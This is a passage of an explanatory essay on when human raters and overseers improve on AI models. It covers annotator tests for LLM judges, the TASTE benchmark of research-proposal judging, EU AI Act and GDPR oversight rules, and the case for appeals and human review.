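The annotators had to search when a label depended on facts, and have an AI run the code when it depended on whether a program worked. They could consult AI models but had to make the decision themselves. Unaided people barely beat the language models' 0.1-point gain, and differences between the datasets the annotators worked on, which were as large as 0.6 points, could explain the gap. Those differences are too small to explain the 3.2-point gain from annotators who used the tools. The study can't separate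 the effect of the tools from that of the stricter procedure, because the annotators got both at once. It also measured the trained model instead of checking the labels directly.

The project's system fetched up to eight similar unlabelled pairs when the reward model got a human-checked pair wrong, and one when the model was right with 90% confidence. Language models then labelled the new pairs using similar human-labelled examples as a guide, which raised the final score by 0.9 points compared with labelling without them. Each human judgment therefore influenced many labels where the reward model was weak. This is a good use of expensive raters, although any mistake in a human label spreads in the same way.

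### Testing whether a model can replace raters

If people add little to a model's labels, developers may want to drop the people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to check this with at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 examples:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each example, see whether the model or that annotator is closer to the remaining annotators' answers. A tie counts for both.
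2. Work out how often the model does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the model.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, which reflects the savings from using a model. The suggested allowance is 20 percentage points for experts and 10 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for each annotator. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

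On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed. But the researchers tried six models with four prompting techniques, so a dataset counted if just one of many attempts succeeded. The models were from GPT-4o's generation, and current ones would probably do better.

A large allowance can let a model pass even if it is somewhat worse than the person. Suppose a pharmacist does at least as well as the model on 85% of 100 examples, and the model does at least as well as the pharmacist on 78%. With an allowance of 20 percentage points, the model only has to be significantly above 65%, so it could pass. That may be reasonable for the tone of a greeting, but developers should set the allowance close to zero for doses.

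Passing Calderon and colleagues' test shows only that the model agrees with people. If two of three annotators rely on an outdated dosing table and so does the model, it will score higher than the third, a pharmacist who checked the current table. Calderon and colleagues suggest variants that compare the model with a single expert or weight annotators by quality, which would help if the developers know which annotators to trust. A sample of 100 examples will probably contain few or none of the rare cases that most need a person.

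### Judging research proposals

Any such test is hard to apply to AI safety research, because nobody can look up whether a proposed project is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark from researchers' opinions and tested how well models predict them. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each proposal received scores from 1 to 5 from four of the researchers, who discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

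Experts' first impressions barely predicted those of other experts. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside their discussion pair 53% of the time. After the discussions, the match rate was 49% overall, but 68% when the researcher reported strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others came from someone misreading the proposal.

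The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores put the pair in the same order 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched that researcher's order 60% of the time, and the rest were close to chance. With so few pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 17-point gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. A newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were released after Fable 5 and were among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks.

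Some of the gap reflects how the test works. The pairs are ones on which a person felt sure, which favours people, and the researchers had talked to a colleague while the models worked alone. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, someone who appears to be one of its creators accepted that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than two researchers who have conferred. Another commenter calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The answer key consists of researchers' opinions, so the benchmark can't show that they are right about which projects would succeed.

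Baig and colleagues also found a cause of the models' mistakes: models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same setup, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question improved models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. A developer who knows of a bias like this can correct the prompt before paying for more human review.

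Larger tests are becoming available, such as SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which contains 1,099 real research proposals with labels drawn from peer reviews. Experts also judged 327 of them from the proposal alone, so models can be compared with people who had the same information.

People have less of an advantage when an experiment can settle the question. In work published by Anthropic, AI agents and 28 experienced researchers developed methods to reduce specific alignment failures, and benchmarks scored the results. The researchers had up to eight hours. The agents' best methods beat theirs, and the agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas. A lab with ten experts to spare should therefore have them debate which problems to study before asking them to tune a method that a benchmark can score. Even then, *TASTE* suggests ignoring opinions they are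 unsure of and haven't discussed.

### What the law requires

European law requires human oversight of some AI systems whether or not it makes them more accurate. The EU's AI Act applies its main oversight rules to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, as well as AI in some medical devices. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give those people support. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two such people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

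These rules cover the people who oversee a system in use, not contractors who label its training data. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage labelling and other data practices properly, but it sets no qualifications for labellers.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and no later than August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations should check the current amended text before assuming a particular duty already applies to them.

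Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where it allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A company can't avoid these rules by having an employee click "approve". Under guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities, oversight must be meaningful, "not just a token gesture", and carried out by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. A clerk who confirms 200 refusals an hour has 18 seconds for each and is unlikely to meet that standard.

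In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A refusal may therefore still involve an automated decision even if a person at the lender signs it.

The law only partly reflects the experimental findings. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. It doesn't warn about people trusting their own judgment too much, which lowered the radiologists' accuracy. Overseers with the authority to overrule a good system will sometimes make its results worse. Organisations can comply without encouraging harmful reversals by recording every reversal, checking a sample against later outcomes, and showing overseers which kinds tend to be right.

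### A human say when the model is more accurate

Letting people appeal can improve decisions even when the reviewers are less accurate than the model. Suppose a model refuses 100,000 applications for a benefit, and 97% of the refusals are correct. If reviewers who are right 80% of the time decided all these cases again, they would correct 2,400 wrongful refusals but overturn 19,400 correct ones. If instead they reviewed only appeals, and 60% of the people who were wrongly refused appealed compared with 5% of the others, they would see 6,650 cases. The refusal would be wrong in 27% of these, compared with 3% of all refusals, and the reviewers would correct 1,440 wrongful refusals and overturn 970 correct ones. Appeals help in this example because applicants know their own circumstances, so those who were wrongly refused are more likely to appeal. A deferral system is similarly designed to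 send reviewers the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong.

Appeals work only if people understand the decision well enough to challenge it and the reviewer looks at the case afresh. A reviewer who runs the same data through the same model will get the same answer. Some people with a good case won't appeal because they are ill or busy, or don't speak the language well, so an appeals process can't replace random checks.

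Unusual cases are another reason to keep a person involved. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl described a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. A pharmacist may likewise know that a patient is vomiting and can't keep tablets down, or that a hospital has changed suppliers and the new tablets are twice as strong. If the record doesn't include this information, the model may still be very confident, so a system that defers to a person only when confidence is low might not refer the case.

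But people too often think they have found a "broken leg," a fact that the model didn't have and that makes the case an exception. Suppose 1% of cases are truly unusual, and on these the reviewer is right 90% of the time and the model 30%. If the reviewer decides only those cases, accuracy rises by 0.6 percentage points. If the reviewer also decides 5% of the ordinary cases, where the reviewer is right 80% of the time and the model 90%, the gain shrinks to about 0.1 points. Asking reviewers to name the fact that the model didn't have is an easy way to tell a real exception from a hunch.

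Reviewers also need enough practice to notice such cases. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. This was an observational study, so other changes could explain the drop. If the AI caused it, a hospital that wants its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes may have to give them some cases without it.

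Accountability is a reason to let a person overrule the model even if the person isn't right more often. A patient harmed by a wrong dose can ask a pharmacist to explain the decision, and a hospital can discipline the pharmacist or change the procedure. But naming a responsible person achieves little if that person had no time or power to intervene. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. If the pharmacist has 18 seconds for each dose, responsibility should rest with whoever set the pace.

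Some decisions also belong to the person they affect, whose right to make them doesn't depend on predicting better than the model. A model might predict better than a patient which of two safe treatments the patient will be happier with a year later. The patient should hear the prediction but can still choose the other treatment.
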